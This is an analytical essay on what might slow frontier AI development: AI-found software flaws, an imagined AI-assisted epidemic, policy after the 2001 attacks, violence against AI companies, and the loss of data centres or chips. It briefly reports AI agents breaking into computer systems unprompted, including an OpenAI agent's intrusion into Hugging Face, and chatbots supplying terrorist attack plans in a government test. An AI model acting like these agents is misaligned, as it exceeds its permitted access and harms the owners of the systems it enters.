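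The attackers in that case had a foreign sponsor, and foreign attackers are convenient to blame. The FBI warned in November 2026 about a Chinese tool that automates much of the work of breaking into computers. Attackers had used it dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). An American politician worried about that tool could support banning Chinese AI at home and still want American companies to build stronger models.

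### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Governments have already faced one AI-related emergency. In August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites (Jacobson, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*, 2026). Word of the flaw leaked before repairs were ready, and officials at Amazon Web Services said hackers had begun "broadly" trying to exploit it. On 21 October, Germany, France and at least four other European countries took some government websites offline, according to MindLounge's *The bug AI found* (2026).

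The shutdowns were precautions and did not mean that anyone had hacked those sites (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell because a successful precaution can look the same afterwards as an unnecessary one.

AI's involvement was obvious this time, and headlines around the world mentioned it. But human programmers had introduced the flaw more than ten years earlier, and AI had helped the defenders find it. Jacobson concluded that security teams needed to use AI to find such flaws before criminals did. The PHP emergency clearly met one of the eight criteria for a successful warning shot, attribution, but clearly failed another, backlash.

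The reaction in Washington was similar. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on AI. They asked for faster development of defensive AI tools and for security standards for AI agents. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they had also called for mandatory safety standards and independent testing a month earlier. Their letters show that a politician can want both more rules for AI developers and more AI.

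Defending against cyberattacks can also cause disruption. Clayton blamed a series of technology failures at banks, airlines and other companies in November on the rush to repair flaws that AI scanners had found. If he is right, ordinary people have suffered more visible disruption from repairs than from the PHP attacks. They could come to resent AI for this, though a passenger who can't check in is more likely to blame the airline.

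A much worse attack could weaken the argument for defensive AI, which is persuasive while people believe that defenders can keep up. If hospitals and power companies adopted the best available tools and attackers still shut them down month after month, a promise of better tools next year would be unconvincing.

### A deliberate epidemic

A disease released by terrorists could kill far more people than a cyberattack probably would, but finding out who was responsible might take much longer. Governments had reported more than seven million COVID-19 deaths by January 2025, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, including unreported ones. Nearly seven years after the first cases, nobody has proved where the virus came from. The FBI, the US Department of Energy and the CIA lean towards a laboratory accident, the last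 two with low confidence, while other American intelligence agencies have favoured a natural origin.

Investigators might therefore need months to establish that an epidemic was deliberate, though they could learn much sooner if a group claimed responsibility or police caught someone. They would then have to connect the attack to AI. A company that runs a chatbot may have records of its customers' conversations, but it would be reluctant to publish embarrassing ones. Nobody keeps central records of how people use open-weight models, so in some cases evidence of AI's role might never appear.

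While investigators worked, the public would want tests, treatments and vaccines. During COVID-19, the US government committed about $18 billion to Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme, and regulators authorised the first vaccine in under a year. AI companies would offer to help after the next epidemic, and frightened governments would probably accept. COVID-19 also did little to interrupt AI research. OpenAI published GPT-3, then by far its largest language model, in May 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown.

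Anger over the pandemic did eventually affect biotechnology, including mRNA vaccines, which had saved a great many lives but which part of the public had come to distrust. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on them, worth nearly $500 million. Three months earlier, the US had cut funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, which some people suspect caused the pandemic. So after an AI-assisted epidemic, it is quite possible that voters would turn against AI-designed medicines before they turned against the training of new models.

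COVID-19 is an imperfect guide because there is no good evidence that anyone released the virus on purpose, and people get angrier about murder than about accidents. If someone did release a virus deliberately, and investigators found the killer's conversations with a well-known chatbot, those conversations would be front-page news. The chatbot's developer would have trouble shifting public attention to vaccines.

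### What governments did after the attacks of 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. A week later, someone began posting letters containing anthrax, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. Few recent shocks have frightened Americans more, and government budgets rose sharply afterwards.

| What the money paid for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All US intelligence agencies | $26.7 billion (1998) | $80.1 billion (2010) |
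| Airport security | About $450 million for screening, paid by airlines (2000) | Over $4 billion at the TSA (2005) |
| US civilian biodefence | About $600 million (2001) | About $4 billion (2002) |
| Biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health | About $50 million (2001) | More than $1.5 billion (2003) |

The comparisons are rough. Inflation and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq explain some of the increase in intelligence spending, and the TSA did more than the airlines' contractors had. The research in the last row is also counted in the biodefence total above it.

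Aviation was the technology the September 11 hijackers used, and within hours regulators ordered every civilian aircraft in American airspace to land. Airliners began flying again two days later, and within two weeks Congress had approved $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees for the airlines. The government then required stricter passenger searches and reinforced cockpit doors. U.S. airlines carried more people in 2004 than in 2000.

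Surveillance expanded for longer. Forty-five days after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to monitor people. Congress did cut off one research programme, Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching enormous collections of personal records. It ended the project's funding in 2003 because of fears about privacy, but other agencies quietly continued parts of the work.

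Biodefence is the closest parallel to AI because the same research can help both attackers and defenders. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the government had responded to the attack by greatly expanding the field it came from. Early suspicion had fallen on al-Qaeda and Iraq, which made more biodefence seem like the natural response, and the government had been funding the expansion for almost seven years by the time the FBI reached its conclusion.

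Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 also required laboratories to register if they held certain dangerous pathogens, and their staff to pass security checks. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied American research on anthrax and Ebola and found that each published paper cost two to five times as much after the new rules. But the extra funding more than made up for this, and the number of papers grew. A licensing law for AI could work the same way, slowing each project while fear of another attack led to funding for more projects.

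AI developers are unlikely to see a thirtyfold increase, though. Biodefence research was tiny in 2001, whereas an extra $20 billion from the Pentagon would add less than 3% to what the four big technology companies already plan to spend this year. After an attack, government support would help developers more by protecting them politically than by funding them.

### The case for a restrictive response

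Some attacks have led governments to ban the attacker's tools. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Parliament voted 119 to one to ban most semi-automatic weapons 26 days later, and owners handed in about 56,000 guns. The cause was clear, the ban was easy to describe, and the affected owners were too few to resist it. The United States has had many mass shootings, but its gun lobby is far stronger, and Congress let its own ban on such weapons expire in 2004.

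AI developers are also easier to blame when there is no criminal to share the blame. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, ties the bill directly to that incident. The break-in did far less damage than the Binance theft, but Congress could not blame it on North Korean hackers.

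The pressure has grown since then. In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives founded a caucus on AI safety. Seven are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). At a hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules after a series of break-ins by AI agents from several leading companies (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Republicans replied that regulators should first use existing laws. That may be hard, because the main American law against hacking requires intent, and in many of these cases no person had asked the agent to break into anything.

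These proposals came after incidents that killed nobody. An attack that killed thousands would make them much easier to pass, and probably harsher. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts already saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order against Anthropic did not count as such a restriction, because the company had already released the model.

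Licensing is the restriction officials could most easily copy from other industries. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes one version based on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a structured argument that it posed no unacceptable threat to national security. The developer would have to report any event that weakened the argument as an incident within 24 hours. A government agency could then investigate and make all relevant developers improve their security. Ortega's plan covers models after release and would not restrict training, but a frightened Congress could extend it to do so.

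A licence to train would cause some delay even if officials always granted it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer starts a new generation of models every 12 months and the licence adds a three-month wait each time. Each generation now takes 15 months, so r, the share of normal progress that continues, is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8. After five years the delay is

D = 60 × (1 − 0.8) = 12 months

Officials could avoid most of the delay by reviewing the next model while the developer was still training the last one. Over time, the licensing authority itself might matter more than the delay. It would give the government a direct way to stop every American developer, which it could use after a second attack.

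Limits on open-weight models might be even more popular after an attack that involved one, because the largest American developers keep their best models closed. They would lose little from the limits and might gain customers. But a ban on open-weight models could only stop future releases, whereas New Zealand could buy back guns that people already owned. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law could ban their use in the United States without preventing their publication. These limits would not slow the frontier much, since development of the leading closed models would continue.

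A complete stop would require people to conclude from the attack that the next generation of models would be too dangerous for anyone to build, including governments and companies with good intentions. After a terrorist attack, people are more likely to draw the narrower conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which is that AI was in the wrong hands. Governments usually respond to that by controlling who may use a tool.

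### What would decide between defence and restriction

Much would depend on whether the attacker needed a frontier model. If an older open-weight model had been enough, developers could fairly argue that stopping the next one would not prevent a repeat. The case for stopping at a particular level of capability would be much stronger if experts agreed that the attack had been impossible until a model at that level came out.

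The attacker's identity matters nearly as much. An attack by a hostile state would invite retaliation and a race to build better AI, as the response to Chinese hacking tools suggests. If the attacker were a lone American who used a popular chatbot, the developer would be the richest and most reachable target for public anger. Evidence that the company had ignored warnings would make that anger worse.

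Public reaction also depends on whether more AI could plausibly have prevented the deaths. It often could for cyberattacks, because AI can find and repair flaws before criminals use them. AI would help less in an epidemic, because even a vaccine designed in a day would take months to test and manufacture, and people would die in the meantime. An AI-assisted epidemic therefore seems more likely than a cyberattack to turn people against AI, provided investigators establish what happened before the public settles on another explanation.

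Rivals might struggle to blame one company, because the leading chatbots share some weaknesses. Greig and Smalley report that the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026, and that all four supplied plans for terrorist attacks. This does not mean the plans would have worked.

After a first attack clearly tied to a leading American model, the government would probably take that model off the market, demand better safeguards and perhaps start licensing, while also buying more AI for defence. A second such attack would be more dangerous for the industry, because developers would already have promised that the new safeguards worked. Even then, the United States could stop only its own developers, and a president who did so would have to justify letting China build the next model.

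## Violence against AI companies and their supporters

A few people have tried to stop AI development, or the data centres behind it, by frightening the people involved. In 2025 and 2026 they threatened employees, attacked a chief executive's home and shot at a city councillor's front door. These attacks injured nobody, and there is no sign that they delayed a frontier model. But deadlier attacks are possible, and violent campaigns against earlier technologies give some idea of what they might achieve.

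### Attacks on developers

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after learning that a former member of Stop AI, a protest group, might want to hurt them, but no attack followed.

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, setting a gate on fire, and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. In court documents quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote about "our impending extinction". He was carrying a text calling for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire hit the house a few days later but gives no motive.

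The main result of the attack was a prosecution. The state charges, including attempted murder, carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), and the federal charges could add as many as 30 years. The US attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. OpenAI continued its work, and in May its best model led Epoch AI's capability index. The company had presumably done most of the work on that model before April, but it went on to release more models.

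*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that the attack has also led executives at other companies to reconsider their security and how they talk about their products. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the same article.

In September, about ten people smashed the windows of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed slogans on its walls. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they also vandalised a nearby AI company's building, but doesn't mention any stolen or wrecked equipment. Police questioned one woman and released her. Mila does not train frontier models, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could be catastrophic.

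### Threats to local officials

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that he kept supporting the project, his colleagues condemned the shooting, and the next council meeting had extra security.

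Indianapolis did later turn against data centres. In July, a city commission refused to impose a moratorium (WIBC, *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward*, 2026), but in August the council voted 23 to 1 for one that would last through 2027. The moratorium still needed the commission's approval and exempted three data centres that the city had approved earlier in the year (McDaniel, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*, 2026).

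The shooting probably had little influence on that vote. Residents had packed public meetings, and a coalition of Black churches had warned councillors in April that they would face opposition at the next election, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). Councillors had good reason to fear losing their seats even without the shooting.

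Elsewhere, the aims of the people making threats are often unclear. The council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium on 3 August and learned of a credible death threat less than two weeks later. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that nobody knows whether the sender supports or opposes data centres. In Salix, Iowa, a town of 300 people, the council postponed its vote on a moratorium because of threatening posts, then rejected the moratorium by three votes to two.

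Threats led a township treasurer in Michigan to resign and a city in Kansas to stop taking public comments in person, according to Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026). Neither change stopped a data centre, and the second made it harder for peaceful opponents to confront their council. Lawful opposition has accomplished far more, since over 500 towns and cities have restricted new data centres.

### Does terrorism work?

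In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the best-known study of the question, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He compared each group's stated aims with what had happened, and graded the results as total, partial, limited or no success. The groups achieved three of their 42 policy aims, or 7%. According to a column in The Jerusalem Post, two of the successes were Hezbollah's, for driving foreign forces out of Lebanon, and the third was the Tamil Tigers' partial success in winning control of areas of Sri Lanka.

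Abrahms graded the groups generously. He counted partial successes as successes, counted limited ones as neither successes nor failures, and credited terrorism even where something else, such as a peace process, might have helped. Groups that mainly attacked civilians still failed, whatever their goals, and those that succeeded had mainly attacked military targets.

Abrahms's explanation is that people judge attackers' aims by the harm they do. If a group blows up a block of flats, the survivors conclude that it wants to kill them, so they see no point in meeting its published demands. Someone who tries to kill an AI executive may believe he is saving humanity, but most people will judge his aims by the attempted murder.

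One weakness of the study is that its list would omit any group that won and disbanded before 2001. If the list missed five such groups, each of which had achieved its only aim, adding them would raise the success rate to 8 out of 47, or 17%. Abrahms also did not compare the listed groups with nonviolent organisations that were equally weak and had equally ambitious aims, many of which would also have failed.

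Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, found that terrorism can win concessions. They compared areas of Israel that suffered different numbers of attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, particularly those in groups that traditionally supported the right. Beyond a certain number of attacks, however, people became less accommodating. Attacks also increased the vote for right-wing parties, but those parties were moving left.

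The comparison within one country makes this stronger causal evidence than Abrahms's tally. But it measures what voters were willing to concede, and the Palestinians did not get a state. The parallel with AI is also poor. Israelis could hope that giving up land would bring peace with an organised opponent. The individuals who threaten AI companies are scattered and have no representative who could promise that the threats would end if the companies gave in.

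### Violent and peaceful campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that this is mainly because peaceful campaigns attract many more people, including some the government relies on. Part of the gap may exist because people turn to violence where peaceful protest looks hopeless. Both kinds of campaign have succeeded less often since 2010.

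The dispute over AI more closely resembles a campaign to change policy in a democracy. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that support for Democratic presidential candidates rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9% in 1968. Wasow used rainfall to help separate the effect of the violence from other causes, since people riot less in the rain. He also found that violence shifted news coverage from civil rights to crime.

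Other studies found that violence could help a cause. Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) reported that support for spending on public schools rose among Los Angeles voters after the 1992 riot. In experiments by Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022), people read about invented climate and animal rights groups. They supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. That may not happen outside experiments, because a movement's opponents have strong reasons to blur the difference between the two groups.

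Wasow's result is the most worrying for people who want to slow AI down. Most Americans already agree that AI is moving too fast, so advocates of a slowdown need the public to keep thinking about AI, but after a murder the news would be about the murderer.

The public may not sympathize with the victim either. After a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 17% of American voters, and 41% of those under 30, considered the killing acceptable. But hostility to an industry doesn't necessarily lead to change. The company appointed a new chief executive within two months, and Congress did not overhaul health insurance in response.

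### Campaigns against earlier technologies

Violent campaigns against technologies have sometimes stopped a project, but they have rarely slowed a whole field.

| Campaign | Effect on particular sites or firms | Effect on the wider field | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–16 | Some employers raised wages for a time | Mechanisation continued | Troops, and the death penalty for breaking machines |
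| Swing riots, England, 1830–31 | Many farmers gave up threshing machines | Slower adoption in the south for years | 19 executions, nearly 500 people transported to Australia |
| Unabomber, United States, 1978–95 | 3 deaths, 23 injuries | None visible | One of the FBI's longest manhunts |
| ETA against the Lemóniz nuclear plant, Spain, 1977–82 | The plant never opened | Six other reactors opened by 1988 | A moratorium in 1984 on unfinished reactors |
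| Destruction of genetically modified crop trials, Europe, from the late 1990s | Lost experiments, expensive security | Fewer trials in Europe, rapid growth elsewhere | Prosecutions and guarded sites |
| Attacks on animal research, Britain, from 1999 | One laboratory cancelled, another delayed by 16 months | More animal experiments in 2010 than in 2000 | New crimes, long sentences, state services for one firm |

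The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines that threatened their wages and jobs. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In Yorkshire, the Luddites attacked mills that trimmed woollen cloth with mechanical shears, but the number of these shears in the county still rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817.

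Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return to use on the same scale. But threshing machines saved farmers little while labour was so cheap, and some farmers sympathised with the rioters. AI developers, by contrast, have customers waiting for better models.

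The Lemóniz nuclear plant is the clearest example of violence succeeding. ETA, an armed Basque separatist group, killed several people connected with the project, including two senior engineers, and work stopped in 1982. Huge peaceful demonstrations against the plant also contributed, as did the fact that Spain was building more power stations than it needed. The government's 1984 moratorium covered other unfinished reactors that ETA had not attacked.

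Campaigners who destroyed genetically modified crops in Britain had some public support. In 2000, a jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they cut down part of a maize trial. In 2012, protesters threatened a wheat trial at Rothamsted Research, a public institute, and guarding it cost about £2.2 million, three times as much as the research. Vandalism on that scale can easily make a small experiment not worth doing. But supermarkets and national governments in Europe had also turned against the crops, and they probably did more than the vandals to keep the crops off the market. Worldwide, farmers planted 190 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2019, up from under 2 million in 1996.

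The campaign against animal research is the clearest example of how violence can lead a government to protect the industry under attack. Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of the cost of security. Later that year, builders left Oxford University's unfinished laboratory after threats, and work did not resume for 16 months. Activists also tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. When its bank and insurers dropped it, the British government provided banking and insurance. Parliament then created new offences to protect animal research, and courts jailed leaders of the campaign for up to 11 years.

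Huntingdon survived, and Oxford opened its laboratory in 2008. During the campaign, a 16-year-old founded a group to defend animal research, and hundreds of people joined its march through Oxford. British scientists carried out about 3.7 million animal procedures in 2010, up from 2.7 million in 2000. Most of the increase came from breeding genetically modified mice, so the campaign might still have slowed the growth.

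### Protection for developers, suspicion of critics

An attack that disrupted one leading AI developer for a month would barely delay frontier AI development, because its rivals would keep working. Some employees might leave out of fear, but many of them would presumably still want to work in AI.

Security also costs AI companies much less relative to their budgets. Protecting Rothamsted's wheat cost about $3.5 million at the time, which is less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 40 minutes. A bill that size might lead a town council or a small start-up to give up a project, but it would be negligible for a frontier developer.

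The government would probably help as well. After the attack on Altman's home, an FBI official promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders", and the White House already treats AI as a contest with China. Police abroad are also taking threats seriously. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after growing frustrated with the chatbot's answers.

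More protection can easily lead to suspicion of people who have done nothing violent. According to Gizchina, police in Philadelphia have monitored social media posts that criticise data centres. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic is building a system to follow anti-AI activism. A company that receives death threats has reason to watch for more, but peaceful critics may hesitate to speak if they expect to be monitored. Frightened developers might also become more secretive, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn about dangerous models.

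Treating every critic as a threat could lead to more violence. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argue that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives. Police have arrested residents at public meetings about data centres, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026), and these arrests will not reassure people who already think protest is useless.

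### What campaigners for a pause say

The main groups that want to pause or stop AI development reject violence. PauseAI, which organises demonstrations in several countries, requires its protesters to stay peaceful. Stop AI blocks the entrances of AI companies but also calls itself nonviolent. After the man behind the OpenAI scare of November 2025 allegedly assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, Stop AI expelled him and then warned the police.

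In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to use air strikes to enforce a ban on large training runs. He faced accusations of encouraging violence, and replied that he meant lawful force by states under an international agreement. He opposes attacks by individuals, partly because they would not work, since other companies would carry on if one stopped.

Critics of these groups argue that warnings of extinction will lead some people to violence, whatever the groups' rules say. The alleged attack on Altman's home makes this hard to dismiss, since the suspect had written about extinction. But the warnings could be true even if publishing them is dangerous, and withholding them would leave the public less able to judge the risk. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die may no longer see the law and ordinary morality as sufficient reasons to avoid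 violence. Campaigners therefore also need to explain that violence would probably not stop AI development and would probably make a treaty harder to get.

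## Loss of data centres and chips through war or disaster

Attacks on AI companies and their supporters damaged a gate, some windows and a front door. Armies can do far more damage, and in 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres. The strikes cut off banks, taxi apps and government offices but had no visible effect on frontier AI. The world is adding computing power so fast that it could replace even a large loss within months. A long interruption in the production of new chips would be much harder to make up for.

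### Strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with drones. In March the attacks damaged two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud business. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a second strike in Bahrain in April. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

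Six months later, the damaged sites in Bahrain and Abu Dhabi were "still mostly offline", according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (groups of one or more data centres). Most customers had already used backups to move to other regions. Amazon is replacing the equipment but has given no date for reopening, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

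The loss was small for a company of Amazon's size. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace. A few weeks before the September announcement, Amazon revealed plans for another $6 billion campus in Louisiana.

The strikes did more to unsettle investment in the Gulf. In 2025 the UAE announced an AI campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Officials are now likely to spread most of the campus over several sites and protect it better, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) in The Straits Times. The newspaper could not establish how this would affect the cost or schedule. OpenAI, which was supposed to be the first tenant, had not signed a lease by mid-September. In October, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) reported that almost all of the region's planned data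 centres were at the design stage. Many were recent proposals, though, and might not have got further in peacetime either.

Building on the UAE campus continued during the war. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developers finished the first two buildings, with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts, by early December. All the AI chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would together draw more than 10 gigawatts, so the two buildings could hold at most 2% of them.

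Russia bombed Ukrainian data centres in September, calling the attacks a "mandatory digital detox". Ukraine responded between 8 and 11 October with drone strikes on three of the six main data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Two shut down completely. Russians could not order taxis, make some payments or read their email, and many other companies went offline because they rented space from Yandex. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reported that search, maps and taxis were coming back on 11 October. But a full recovery was likely to take months, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and had given up on recovering the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer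 Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

Yandex also lost the use of its three supercomputers, which were important for AI and were in the data centres that Ukraine hit. They ran on American A100 chips, which sanctions make very hard for Russia to replace. The strikes will probably set Russian AI back, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts "minimal effect" on the global race, because Russia is perhaps three to five years behind the United States and China.

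### Frontier training after the strikes

Nobody has published a measurement of how the strikes affected frontier training, but the available figures show no sign of a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, six months after the first Gulf strikes. Its estimated training compute, about 940 septillion calculations, is the highest listed by Our World in Data, although about half of the notable models in the data have no estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

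This is roughly what one would expect, since Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 mainly to serve local customers, and American developers' largest training sites are in the United States. The strikes therefore tested how well ordinary cloud services cope with a war. They are little evidence of what would happen if a developer lost the chips it was using to train its next model. It would lose the unfinished run only if it had no recent copy elsewhere, but it would need another data centre to continue training.

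Replacement computing capacity could be hard to find. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A developer that lost chips would have to outbid other customers for replacements or serve fewer of its own users for a while.

### How long compute takes to recover

If the world loses a share x of its compute, it has 1 − x left. If the remainder then grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the old level after t years, where (1 − x)gᵗ = 1. Solving for t gives

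t = ln(1/(1 − x)) ÷ ln g

With threefold growth, losing 10% of all compute costs about five weeks, and losing half costs about 7.6 months.

Recent growth has been slower than that. AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that average includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions of new chips grew about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant. The best current value of g is therefore about 2.6.

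| Share of compute lost | Time lost if g = 2 | Time lost if g = 2.6 | Time lost if g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 4 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 5 months | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 8.7 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 29 months | 23 months |

An earthquake, flood or fire is very unlikely to destroy even 10% of the world's AI compute, because the chips are spread over many regions and several countries. A loss of half is hard to imagine without a war between great powers, which would almost certainly also change the rate at which compute grows afterwards.

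The formula overstates the delay from a loss of chips alone. It is based on new chip deliveries shrinking in proportion to the surviving stock, but factories could keep producing at the same rate after a data centre was destroyed. If the world's compute is one unit, factories would add 1.6 units over the next year at current growth. If a disaster destroyed half a unit and the deliveries still arrived, the world would have 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 units at the end of the year instead of 2.6. It would then be 2.7 months behind schedule, compared with 8.7 months on the day of the disaster, and about one month behind after another year. The new chips would also need buildings and electricity, which take longer to replace, so the true delays probably lie between these figures and the formula's 8.7 months.

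Better algorithms would shorten the delay to the frontier. If they still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.8-fold a year (2.6 × 3). Losing half the world's chips would delay the frontier by ln 2 ÷ ln 7.8 years, or about four months, even if the chip stock never caught up with its earlier trend.

A country that cannot buy chips recovers far more slowly. If sanctions held the growth of Russia's AI compute to 20% a year, for example, it would take 3.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2) to recover from losing half of it. A country with free access to new chips would recover from the same proportional loss in less than nine months.

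### Why an interruption of chip production is worse

Destroying chips causes a one-time loss that new production can replace, whereas stopping production cuts off that new supply. If every AI chip factory closed for a year and then resumed at its old rate, the world would lose no existing chips, but its compute would stay 12 months behind schedule until factories expanded faster than they had planned.

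Taiwan dominates the production of advanced chips. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. In 2024, they estimated that it had 69% in 2022 and would have 47% in 2032, as new factories open in the United States and elsewhere. Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher than its share of advanced chips overall, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading American designs, though it has begun making some of them in Arizona.

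Published estimates of the effects of a conflict over Taiwan mostly concern the world economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of global output, and that a blockade would cost about 5% of global output in its first year. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, had earlier estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. The estimates differ partly because Rhodium counted the activity directly disrupted and left out effects such as the response of governments and central banks.

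Recovery would depend mainly on whether the factories survived. A blockade might leave them intact, so they could restart once shipping resumed. If a war destroyed them, other countries would have to build replacements, which would take at least three years and $350 billion, according to a 2021 estimate. That sum is less than half of what four American technology companies plan to invest this year, so time and skilled workers would be bigger obstacles than money.

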